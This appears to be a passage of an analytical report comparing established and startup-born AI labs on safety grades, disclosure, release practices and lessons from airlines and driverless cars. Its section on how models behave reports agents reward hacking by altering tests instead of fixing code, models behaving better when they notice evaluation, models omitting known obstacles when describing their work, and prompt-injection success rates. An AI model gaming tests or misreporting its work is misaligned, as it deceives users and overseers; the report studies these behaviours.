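Under staged release, a lab is expected to narrow access when something goes wrong, but customers build products on a model within days, and withdrawing it breaks those products. Mondaq's legal note on the June order warns that companies that had connected Fable 5 to their internal tools or customer services might lose them, even if all their staff were American. Some might not know they depended on it, because their software automatically switched to the newest model.

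This disruption hurts the lab's reputation. Anthropic apologized to its customers in June, although it was obeying an order it disagreed with. Even a delay in access can annoy people. In September, Sam Altman apologized for a messy launch after paying subscribers found that only users of OpenAI's cybersecurity platform had Astra, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI reset subscribers' usage limits as compensation. Customers blamed the company for the cautious part of the release because they could see the delay but not any harm it prevented.

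These costs can stop a lab from fixing a fault, even if it would have delayed the launch had it known about the fault earlier. Suppose a fault takes a month to fix and has a 2% chance of causing a failure that costs the company $10 billion. The expected loss is $200 million. The table uses invented figures for the cost of that month.

| When the lab finds the fault | Lost sales | Customers who leave | Total cost of the repair | Better choice for the company |
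|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | $100 million | None | $100 million | Repair |
| First stage, 5% of customers | $100 million | $15 million | $115 million | Repair |
| After full launch | $100 million | $300 million | $400 million | Leave the model running |

The fault is equally dangerous in every row. After the full launch, the company leaves the model running because withdrawing it would drive away customers, and the people the fault might harm have no say in that decision. The best economic argument for staging is that it lets a lab discover faults while correcting them still costs little. This benefit disappears if the first stage is too short for the fault to appear. It also shrinks if the company announces the date of the wider launch in advance, since postponing the launch would then disappoint people waiting for it.

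Labs can make a faulty release less disruptive to correct by withdrawing the model less abruptly. Meta took Galactica offline after three days in 2022, before many people relied on it, but a lab with millions of business customers needs a substitute ready. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, most Claude applications send it to an older Opus model, and outside programmers can set up the same fallback in their own products. If a fault forces Anthropic to withdraw Fable again, products without a fallback will stop working, while the rest will give weaker answers for a while.

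## How the two kinds of lab compare on published measures

Labs usually describe their own reviews and release stages favorably, so comparing established companies with labs that began as startups requires measures that outsiders apply to both. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices, a group of university researchers scores how much they disclose, and the security company Gray Swan tests how their models behave. Neither kind of lab consistently scores better on any of these measures.

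### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a 35-question survey. They sorted it into six domains containing 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before release. Seven reviewers graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains closest to their expertise, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain and then across the six.

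The table gives each company's overall score and its grades in the two domains most closely related to model release. Risk assessment covers the tests companies run on their current models. Current harms covers the models' safety benchmark results, the strength of their safeguards and the harm they have reportedly caused.

| Lab | Kind | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
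|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Startup-born | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | Startup-born | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Established | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | Established | 1.32 | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | Startup-born | 0.88 | F | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba | Established | 0.87 | F | C− | No |
| xAI | Startup-born | 0.65 | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Startup-born | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
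| Mistral | Startup-born | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The numerical scores are a better guide than the overall letter grades, because the institute grades OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its summary table and a C+ in its text.

The three established companies average 1.40 and the six startup-born labs average 1.21. But startup-born labs hold the top two places and the bottom three, and none of them scores within 0.3 points of their average. The gap is also small enough to arise by chance, since 30 of the 84 possible groups of three among the nine companies (36%) average at least 1.40. Without Mistral, which the institute graded for the first time in this edition, the startup-born average rises to 1.39, almost equal to the established companies' average.

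The result also depends on how we classify xAI. The next table shows how the averages change if xAI counts as established because SpaceX owns it.

| Measure | Established, by origin | Startup-born, by origin | Established, with xAI | Startup-born, without xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.40 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| Risk assessment | 1.20 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Current harms | 1.47 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.42 |

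On the overall score and on current harms, whichever group includes xAI comes second. With only nine cases, a single company can decide the outcome, and xAI is one of the hardest to classify. Someone could therefore make either kind of lab look more careful on these measures by choosing which group to put it in.

The established companies keep their lead on risk assessment either way, but grades in this domain mostly reflect whether a lab publishes substantial tests or almost nothing. Google DeepMind got the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI, and Alibaba got the same F as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. No company had run a human uplift trial, which compares what people can do with and without a model's help, on the model the reviewers graded. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay some of their outside testers.

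Having a published safety framework does not guarantee a good grade for current harms. xAI has a framework and Alibaba has none, so xAI got a D for frameworks and Alibaba got a D−. But xAI failed on current harms after Grok produced sexualized images of real people, while Alibaba earned a C− with benchmark results that surprised reviewers. Meta also has a framework, but got a D− for harms partly because of its record on children's safety, which led to a $375 million jury finding. Only one of the six domains measures outcomes, so outcomes make up about a sixth of the overall score.

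### Changes between editions

The institute has published four editions since December 2024. The table compares the last three, using the scores in the summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the latest report. The last two columns include only the seven labs that appear in all three editions.

| Edition | All established companies | All startup-born labs | Google DeepMind and Meta | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek |
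|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| Winter 2025 | 1.39 | 1.66 | 1.59 | 1.66 |
| Summer 2026 | 1.40 | 1.21 | 1.67 | 1.39 |

The labs that began as startups led in one edition and trailed in the next, while the average for the two established companies that the institute has graded in every edition rose slightly each time, although Google DeepMind's score fell from 2.08 to 2.01 in the latest. Meta has risen the furthest. According to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post relaying coverage in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Meta failed the first edition, and only Anthropic, with a C, scored above a D+.

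Most of the change in startup-born labs' scores came from the weaker labs. Anthropic scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year, though its practices probably didn't change that much. The institute also changed its panel from six reviewers in summer 2025 to eight that winter and seven in 2026, and it raised the number of indicators from 33 to 35 and then 37. The two newest indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, both count toward current harms. A change of a few tenths of a point may therefore be due to a new reviewer or question as easily as to a change in the lab's practices.

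In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. Two of the three, Anthropic and OpenAI, began as startups. According to the reviewers' comments, Meta has since reported more tests, while Anthropic has gone from being the only company with human trials on biological risk to having none for the model they graded.

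### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure with a stricter method than the institute's. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they publish, from the sources of their training data to the rules for their users. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The scores cover each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 or Grok 3.

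The average was 41 out of 100. IBM, which sells models to businesses, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The table shows the scores of the nine labs that also appear in this comparison, along with the three groups of questions most relevant to a release decision.

| Lab | Kind | Total (of 100) | Release process (of 8) | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Startup-born | 46 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
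| Google | Established | 41 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | Established | 39 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | Startup-born | 35 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | Startup-born | 32 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | Established | 31 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Established | 26 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Startup-born | 18 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | Startup-born | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The four established companies have an average total score of 34, and the five startup-born labs average 29. Moving xAI to the established group again reverses the order, with established companies averaging 30 and startup-born labs 33. The established companies disclose more about the release process, which includes routine items such as change logs and terms of use. The startup-born labs disclose more about risks and safeguards, but only because of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both differences remain whichever group includes xAI.

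Wan and colleagues compared established firms with startups and reported averages of 46.4 and 35.6, respectively. They list xAI as established because it now includes the social network X, but the 46.4 average leaves xAI out. With the final scores and their own list, the averages are nearly equal, at 41.0 for established firms and 40.4 for startups. Without IBM, the established firms would average only 30.

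The type of customer a company serves seems to matter more than the company's age. Four developers that sell mainly to businesses had an average score of 68, while seven that serve both businesses and the public averaged 30. Two of the top three, Writer and AI21 Labs, are startups. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of the model's risk and so wants information about data, tests and safeguards. This fits the theory that reputation works best when buyers can check quality. But the business-focused group is small, and it includes Amazon, which scored only 39.

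The researchers also asked about risk thresholds, the levels at which a company would consider a model too dangerous to release or in need of more checks. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed theirs. Alibaba, an established company, did not, and neither did the startup-born labs DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. xAI has since published thresholds.

Companies now disclose less than they used to. The average score fell from 58 in 2024, although the researchers made the test harder by replacing or changing all but nine questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same harder questions and lost six points or fewer, so the larger falls at Meta, an established company, and at Mistral and OpenAI, which began as startups, probably reflect real changes.

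### When system cards appear

A system card is most useful on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to rely on the model. Both kinds of lab have missed that date. In 2025, Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta released Llama 4 the same year without a technical report. OpenAI published its card for GPT-4o almost three months late in 2024.

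Wan and colleagues checked whether 13 companies tested their flagship model for risks before release and published the results when they released it. Only four did, including two of the nine labs in the table, Anthropic and OpenAI. The table's other three startup-born labs (DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not, and neither did any of its four established companies (Google, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba).

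A company may publish a model card late because it skipped the tests, or because it ran them in time and took weeks to write them up. If it skipped them, executives chose to release the model without knowing its risks. If it was only slow to publish, customers and outside researchers were left uninformed, but the release decision may have been sound. Google tests its models extensively, so the second explanation is more plausible for Gemini 2.5. Companies could settle the question by dating each test in the card.

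### How the models behave

Documents can't show whether a model does what its developer intended. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker on 1 December that runs the same safety tests on models from many labs. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well without doing the task. For example, a programming agent might alter the test that checks its code instead of fixing the code. The table shows how often five models cheated across 25 scenarios.

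| Model | Lab | Kind | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Startup-born | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Startup-born | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Startup-born | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Startup-born | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Established | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 cheated more than 60 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, although both come from labs that began as startups. Google has only one model in the table, and its Gemini 4 models may behave differently. A company's cheaper or older model can behave far worse than its flagship and still have many users.

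The ranking also changes with the test. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers who had 15 attempts succeeding in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. Anthropic's models did almost as well, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia is an established company and Moonshot is a startup, but both publish model weights. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter said that companies hosting an open model themselves need it to behave reasonably by default, since they don't get the developer's other protections.

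The small differences between the top models may be partly luck. If Gray Swan had run each scenario ten times, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated in two of 250 runs and Fable 5.2 in about ten, so a few unusual runs could close much of that gap. Luck could not explain the gap between either model and Grok 4.7.

Models may also behave better because they notice they are being tested. OpenAI's system card reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that developers should therefore expect evaluations to become more misleading. The same card reports that the new models were more likely to omit known obstacles when describing their work, so a model that rarely cheats in a test may still mislead its users.

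Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it ranks. It does private evaluations for AI labs, and it developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of OpenAI, lists Kolter as a board member of the foundation that controls the company. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It also publishes the results. Nvidia's poor score suggests that Gray Swan did not favor its partner, but an outside group should repeat the tests on which OpenAI did best.

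### What distorts the scores

Answering the graders' questions seems to raise a company's score. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey average 1.83, and the four that did not average 0.58. That gap is more than six times the one between established and startup-born labs. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but not answering also lowers a company's score, because one of the indicators is whether it completed the survey. Fortune (2025) reports that five of eight companies answered the previous edition. xAI's score fell partly because of the Grok scandals, and may also have fallen because the company stopped answering in 2026, after taking part in every earlier edition.

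Wan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sent each company its initial scores and let it correct or add information. Scores rose by almost ten points on average, while the gap between the two kinds of lab is only five points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Microsoft, one of the largest established companies, was among those that refused. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it either, so neither index can show how it compares.

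Location also affects the grades. The five companies with US owners average 1.78 in the AI Safety Index, and the three Chinese companies and Mistral average 0.64. Among the US-owned companies, the startup-born labs average 1.86 and the others 1.67. Among the Chinese companies, Alibaba scores 0.87, while Z.ai and DeepSeek average 0.68. In the summer 2025 edition, the institute acknowledged that the index rewards self-governance and disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. The institute now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, but a company that reports its tests privately to a regulator will still have less to show the public.

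Mistral objects for a different reason. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that, when asked about its last place, the company said the institute's framework does not suit how it develops models, which customers can download and modify. Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as whether a developer stops customers from training the safeguards out of a model, which is much harder after the weights are public. But a company can still test a model before publishing its weights, and Mistral got an F for risk assessment. It has more reason to test before release than a lab that can withdraw its model.

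Reviewers' opinions influence the grades too. The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, and it devotes one of the six domains to existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes such as human extinction. Under another indicator, companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could test every release thoroughly and still reject that call. Dropping the existential safety domain would barely change the comparison, though, because both kinds of lab average below a D− in it. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

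Wan and colleagues found that developers are most secretive about the models that probably took the most computing power to train. IBM reported spending about $10 million to build its small flagship model, so it had fewer commercial secrets to protect and its product was probably less dangerous. Google and OpenAI differ in age, but both may publish less than IBM because they are competing to build the strongest models.

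Incident counts make popular products look worse. Suppose one chatbot has 500 million users and 50 reported incidents, and another has 10 million users and five. The first has ten times as many incidents, but the second has five times as many per user. Outsiders can't adjust real labs' counts for usage, because no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Journalists also pay more attention to famous products, so the second chatbot may have caused harm that nobody reported.

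Public grading may change what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute intends its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Wan and colleagues gave five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, transparency scores between 31 and 46. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, reputational risk pushes them toward middling scores, which a company can reach by publishing more policies without testing its models for longer.

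### What a fair test would need

A better comparison would treat each release as a case, instead of giving each company one grade. It would include models that a lab delayed or never released, since a willingness to hold back is one of the signs of care. For each model, researchers would need:

- the dates on which testing began and ended, and any change to the planned launch date and the reason for it
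- the problems that testers found, and whether the lab fixed them before launch
- the date of the system card, and the results of the same outside tests on every lab's model
- serious incidents per million users, and how long the lab took to correct each one

To compare the two kinds of lab fairly, researchers would have to label each lab as established or startup before looking at the results, then report the results both by the lab's origin and by its current owner. They should compare models of similar ability, and hosted models only with other hosted models. Graders could work from documents without company names, although they would still recognize some famous models.

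There are too few companies to compare the two kinds of lab reliably. The nine scores in the AI Safety Index have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, of about 0.85 points. At that spread, a study would need about 12 labs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual statistical standard. It would need more than 300 of each to have the same chance of detecting the 0.19-point gap in the 2026 edition.

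Counting releases instead of companies would give more cases, but they would not be fully independent, because the same executives and safety staff decide on all of a lab's releases. Ten releases from Google are weaker evidence about established companies in general than one release from each of ten companies would be. Comparing the same lab before and after a change of owner would avoid some of the differences between labs.

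The labs already hold most of the data for such a study, and they could publish much of it without revealing how they build their models. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could collect the dates and objections in a common format. The auditors would not cover Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai, whose release decisions outsiders know least about.

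## What evidence from other industries adds

Nine or ten labs are too few to reveal a modest difference between established companies and startups. Other industries have had hundreds of firms and decades of recorded outcomes, so researchers could check whether newcomers have more accidents and how much an accident harms the company responsible. Airlines offer the best evidence, because US investigators record every serious accident and name the airline.

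### New airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 a US government board controlled air fares and decided which companies could fly which routes. Congress then opened the market, and new airlines quickly entered. Critics feared that the newcomers would have inexperienced managers and would fly old aircraft without maintaining them, according to *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage's (1988) summary of a conference on the subject.

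Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, measured the risk of death per flight, which counts each fatal accident in proportion to the share of passengers it killed. From 1977 to 1986, the risk was about one in eleven million on the large airlines that had dominated the main domestic routes before deregulation. The new jet airlines averaged twelve times the risk of the older carriers between 1979 and 1986, although most of the new airlines had perfect records.

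That ratio is based on very few crashes. According to *Fear of Flying?*, a research review by Rose (1991), only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, and each had one fatal accident. With only three crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times that rate, so the new airlines could have been anywhere from about 2.5 to 35 times as dangerous as the older ones.

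Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, reports that Kanafani and Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones from 1982 to 1985. They looked at maintenance spending, government inspections, near collisions and accidents, and could not show that the newcomers had a worse safety record. They found weak evidence that new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance.

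The two studies disagree largely because Barnett and Higgins counted deaths, while Kanafani and Keeler counted all accidents, most of which kill nobody. Oster and Zorn, whose results Rose also reviews, found both patterns in one set of data. From 1979 to 1985, their newer jet airlines had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with 0.22 for the established carriers, but the two groups did not differ significantly on five of six broader safety measures.

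The researchers also had to decide which airlines were new. Kanafani and Keeler counted Continental as new because it had emerged from bankruptcy. They classed Southwest as new but Pacific Southwest as established, though both had flown within a single state before deregulation. Other researchers counted World Airlines as new, although it had run charter flights for years. Its two accidents in five years amounted to 51 per million departures. The AI comparison has the same weakness, because moving xAI from one group to the other reverses several of the differences between the group averages.

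Later studies found a smaller gap than Barnett and Higgins did. *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared airlines in their first five years with older ones.

| Study | Airlines and period | Measure | New airlines compared with established ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins | New jet airlines and older large carriers, 1979–86 | Passenger death risk per flight | Twelve times as high |
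| Kanafani and Keeler | 25 new and 20 established, 1982–85 | All accidents | No significant difference |
| GAO | 262 new and established, 1990–94 | Accidents per 100,000 departures | 0.60 against 0.36 |
| Savage | 14 new and 14 established, 1991–95 | Accidents and lesser incidents per 100,000 departures | 7.59 against 5.05 |

The gap GAO found between the accident rates of new and established airlines came almost entirely from new airlines flying larger aircraft, which had 1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.30 at their established counterparts. The higher rate reflects about four accidents at three airlines, and the other 26 new airlines in the group had none. Savage calls his comparison a quick analysis, and the new airlines in it reported fewer pilot errors than the established ones.

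The airline record therefore partly supports the worry about newcomers, but few new airlines were close to the average. Most had no accidents, and a few had nearly all the safety problems. Labs that began as startups show a similar spread, with Anthropic at the top of the AI Safety Index and Mistral at the bottom. A customer or regulator learns more from a company's record than from its age.

A company's rapid growth may be more dangerous than its youth. At new airlines with larger aircraft, the rate of safety incidents more than tripled between the first and second years of operation. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, told GAO that they did not know why new airlines had more incidents, but suspected that fleets had grown faster than the companies could train staff and maintain aircraft. An AI lab that gains users faster than it can hire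 safety staff may have the same problem, whatever its age.

Licensing limits the comparison between airlines and AI companies. A new US airline needs two approvals before its first flight, one covering its managers and finances and the other its aircraft, staff and manuals. The studies therefore compare established airlines with newcomers that regulators had already approved. Rose reports that Evans, using data on 105 airlines, found that new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established ones, and suspected that closer government scrutiny was the reason. No US law requires a license to release an AI model, so careless newcomers face no such barrier.

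New airlines also brought benefits that an accident count leaves out. Savage estimates that about 1.3 fewer people a year would have died if established airlines had flown the newcomers' routes. But deregulation as a whole made flying cheaper, which saved 200 to 300 lives a year because people flew instead of driving. Savage could measure both the harm and the benefit in lives. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the benefits of releasing an AI model earlier, so a lab that cites those benefits to defend a fast release is asking outsiders to trust its guess.

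### Profits and accidents

An airline's finances may explain more about its accident rate than its age does. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and asked whether a financially bad year led to more accidents the next year. An airline whose operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) was 7.6 percentage points higher could expect about 7% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

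The estimate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. That makes it unlikely that good management explains both the higher profits and the safer flights.

The link between profit and safety was strongest at smaller airlines. Rose also examined less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. The smallest airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of profit margin. At the largest, profit had no clear effect on accidents, and higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. Similarly, an AI lab that searches hard for failures will have more to disclose.

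Rose suggests several reasons why safety at large airlines might be less sensitive to a year of low profits. Large airlines may find it easier to raise money, the public may know more about their safety, and the FAA may watch them more closely. Her data don't distinguish between these reasons. The first supports the idea that a startup with a year's cash will cut testing before a rich company does. The other two depend on outside scrutiny, which a large AI company gets only if someone is checking its models.

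Savage has two reservations about Rose's result. Three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, when richer airlines may have been quicker to buy a safer generation of jets. Financially troubled airlines also had good safety records in the early 1980s, which seems to contradict the result. Savage suggests that safety may build up over time, so an airline that has trained its pilots well can cut training for a while before accidents increase. An AI lab that cut its safety staff could likewise look safe for months, and reporters and customers would see no reason to object.

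Financial pressure also affects the people responsible for applying safety rules. In a 1986 survey by the main US pilots' union, 10% of pilots reported frequent pressure to fly with more equipment out of order than the rules allowed, and another 40% reported occasional pressure. Savage notes that the union had an interest in the answer. Even so, detailed written safety rules did not stop managers from pressing the pilots who applied them, and most AI labs' rules are much vaguer.

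The result doesn't apply well to a lab with as much cash as Anthropic. It could apply to a small lab between funding rounds. But even the smaller airlines in Rose's study were large by the standards of the industry, and none resembled a company of 30 people.

### What a crash costs an airline

Airlines insure against most direct costs of a crash but can't insure against losing passengers. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) therefore treats the fall in an airline's share price as a rough test of reputation. According to Rose's review, the study covered 74 fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985. After the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day, after adjusting for market movements. The average loss over two days was about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Borenstein and Zimmerman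 call the loss statistically significant but quite small compared with what the accidents cost society.

Mitchell and Maloney studied 34 crashes that investigators blamed on pilots and found that the airlines' shares fell about 2.3% over two days. They estimated that higher insurance premiums, rather than damage to the airlines' reputations, explained a third to a half of the loss.

Airline passengers mostly came back after accidents. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that accidents had almost no effect on demand before deregulation. For 13 later accidents, they estimated a total loss over four months equal to 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero.

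The history of the DC-10 suggests that regulators can matter more than passengers. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell about 10% in four days, and another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the FAA did not ground the fleet, and the manufacturer's shares moved with the market. A third of passengers booking on the affected routes in the first two weeks avoided the aircraft, but within eight weeks its share of bookings was back to within 10% of the earlier level.

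The 1979 grounding also shows how one failure affects other companies. Shares in American Airlines, which had operated the crashed aircraft, fell 5.3% on the announcement. Shares in other airlines with DC-10s fell 2.9%, and those in airlines without them were unaffected. A serious flaw in one lab's model should similarly hurt companies that build products on it more than companies that use another lab's. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern less well, because other labs turned out to have similar weaknesses.

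Rose points out that a small fall in an airline's share price after a crash can have two opposite explanations. Passengers may be too poorly informed to punish a careless airline, or they may already expect rare crashes at every airline, so that one more tells them little. For example, if people think one airline in ten is careless, and a careless airline crashes twice as often as a careful one, a crash raises the chance that this airline is careless from 10% to only 18%. If the second explanation is right, reputation may be working well, because an airline that cut corners would lose far more once people found out. Small falls in share price after AI failures are ambiguous in the same way.

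Suppose the hypothetical trillion-dollar company, which chose to wait when a failure would cost it 2% of its value, would instead lose the airline figure of 1.3%. Testing that cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 5% would then be worth $650 million, so the company would still wait if releasing early gained it $300 million. If a rival raised that gain to $700 million, the company would release, though it would still have waited at a 2% loss. A failure that caused only online criticism would deter it less. Nicolas, Desroziers and colleagues (2023), in *ESG Reputation Risk Matters*, found an average fall of 0.29% after 665 surges of criticism on social media about large US companies. At that loss, waiting would be worth $145 million, and the company would release even without a rival.

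Airlines are also a case where reputational penalties are especially likely, because a crash happens at a known moment to a named company and government investigators publish the cause. When an AI model misleads voters or weakens students' skills, there is no event as clear to investigate. If a crash that kills dozens of people costs an airline 1.3%, such diffuse harm will probably cost an AI company less.

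### Driverless cars and their owners

Driverless cars resemble AI models more closely than aircraft do, because they depend on software that learns from data and can fail in situations its developers did not foresee. Both established companies and startups develop them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber was then a venture-backed private company about a year from going public. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention but also criticized Uber's safety culture. Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

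Ownership by an established company did not protect Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Alphabet's Waymo has a better record. Its own analyses show fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, although it has recalled its software several times.

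Three companies are too few to show whether rich owners make driverless cars safer, but Cruise and Waymo show that a rich owner doesn't guarantee safety. Regulators add a further check, as California could take away Cruise's permits within weeks. Officials can also compare driverless car companies by crashes per mile, but AI labs publish no equivalent of miles driven.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

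AI risk now affects companies far beyond the AI labs, so researchers can test the effect of company size across the whole economy. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. It used 539 public documents, including every company's annual report, to check whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or mattered, even if it described no response.

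Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate the share at 62% for the largest 1,000, plus or minus about eight points. Because that group includes the top 100, the two figures imply that about 65% of the companies ranked 101 to 1,000 acknowledged none.

Some of that gap comes from differences in the kinds of business in each group. The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, compared with two in the sample of 100 smaller companies. But the gap remains within industries. Information companies, which include software and telecommunications firms, acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks in the top 100. The published averages imply that smaller information companies acknowledged about 2.9, though the sample contained only seven of them.

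Larger companies therefore tend to say more about AI risk, but the evidence that they do more to reduce it is much weaker. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported some action to reduce AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to match an action to a risk. Large companies also have more staff to write reports, and more investors and journalists asking for them.

Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and only two acknowledged misalignment, in which a system acts against its users' or designers' goals. The researchers found no link between how severe 272 AI risk experts judged a risk to be and how often companies acknowledged it. This fits the annual filings, in which companies described harms close to their products and left out harms to society.

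None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged what the researchers call competitive dynamics, the risk that developers race to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Three years earlier, Google had shortened its reviews to catch up with ChatGPT. A company may fully understand this pressure without describing it to investors, but its silence keeps outsiders from asking what it does to resist the pressure.

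All 200 companies were publicly traded, and even the smallest was worth far more than a typical startup, so the study compares very large companies with slightly smaller ones. It does not include OpenAI and the other private labs, or Anthropic, which was not yet publicly traded when the researchers collected their documents. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned pressure from less constrained competitors, but a prospectus must describe risks in more detail than an annual report, so the contrast with the larger companies is not quite fair. At its current value, Anthropic would rank among the 100 largest companies, and a repeat of the study could compare its annual report directly with Alphabet's and Microsoft's.
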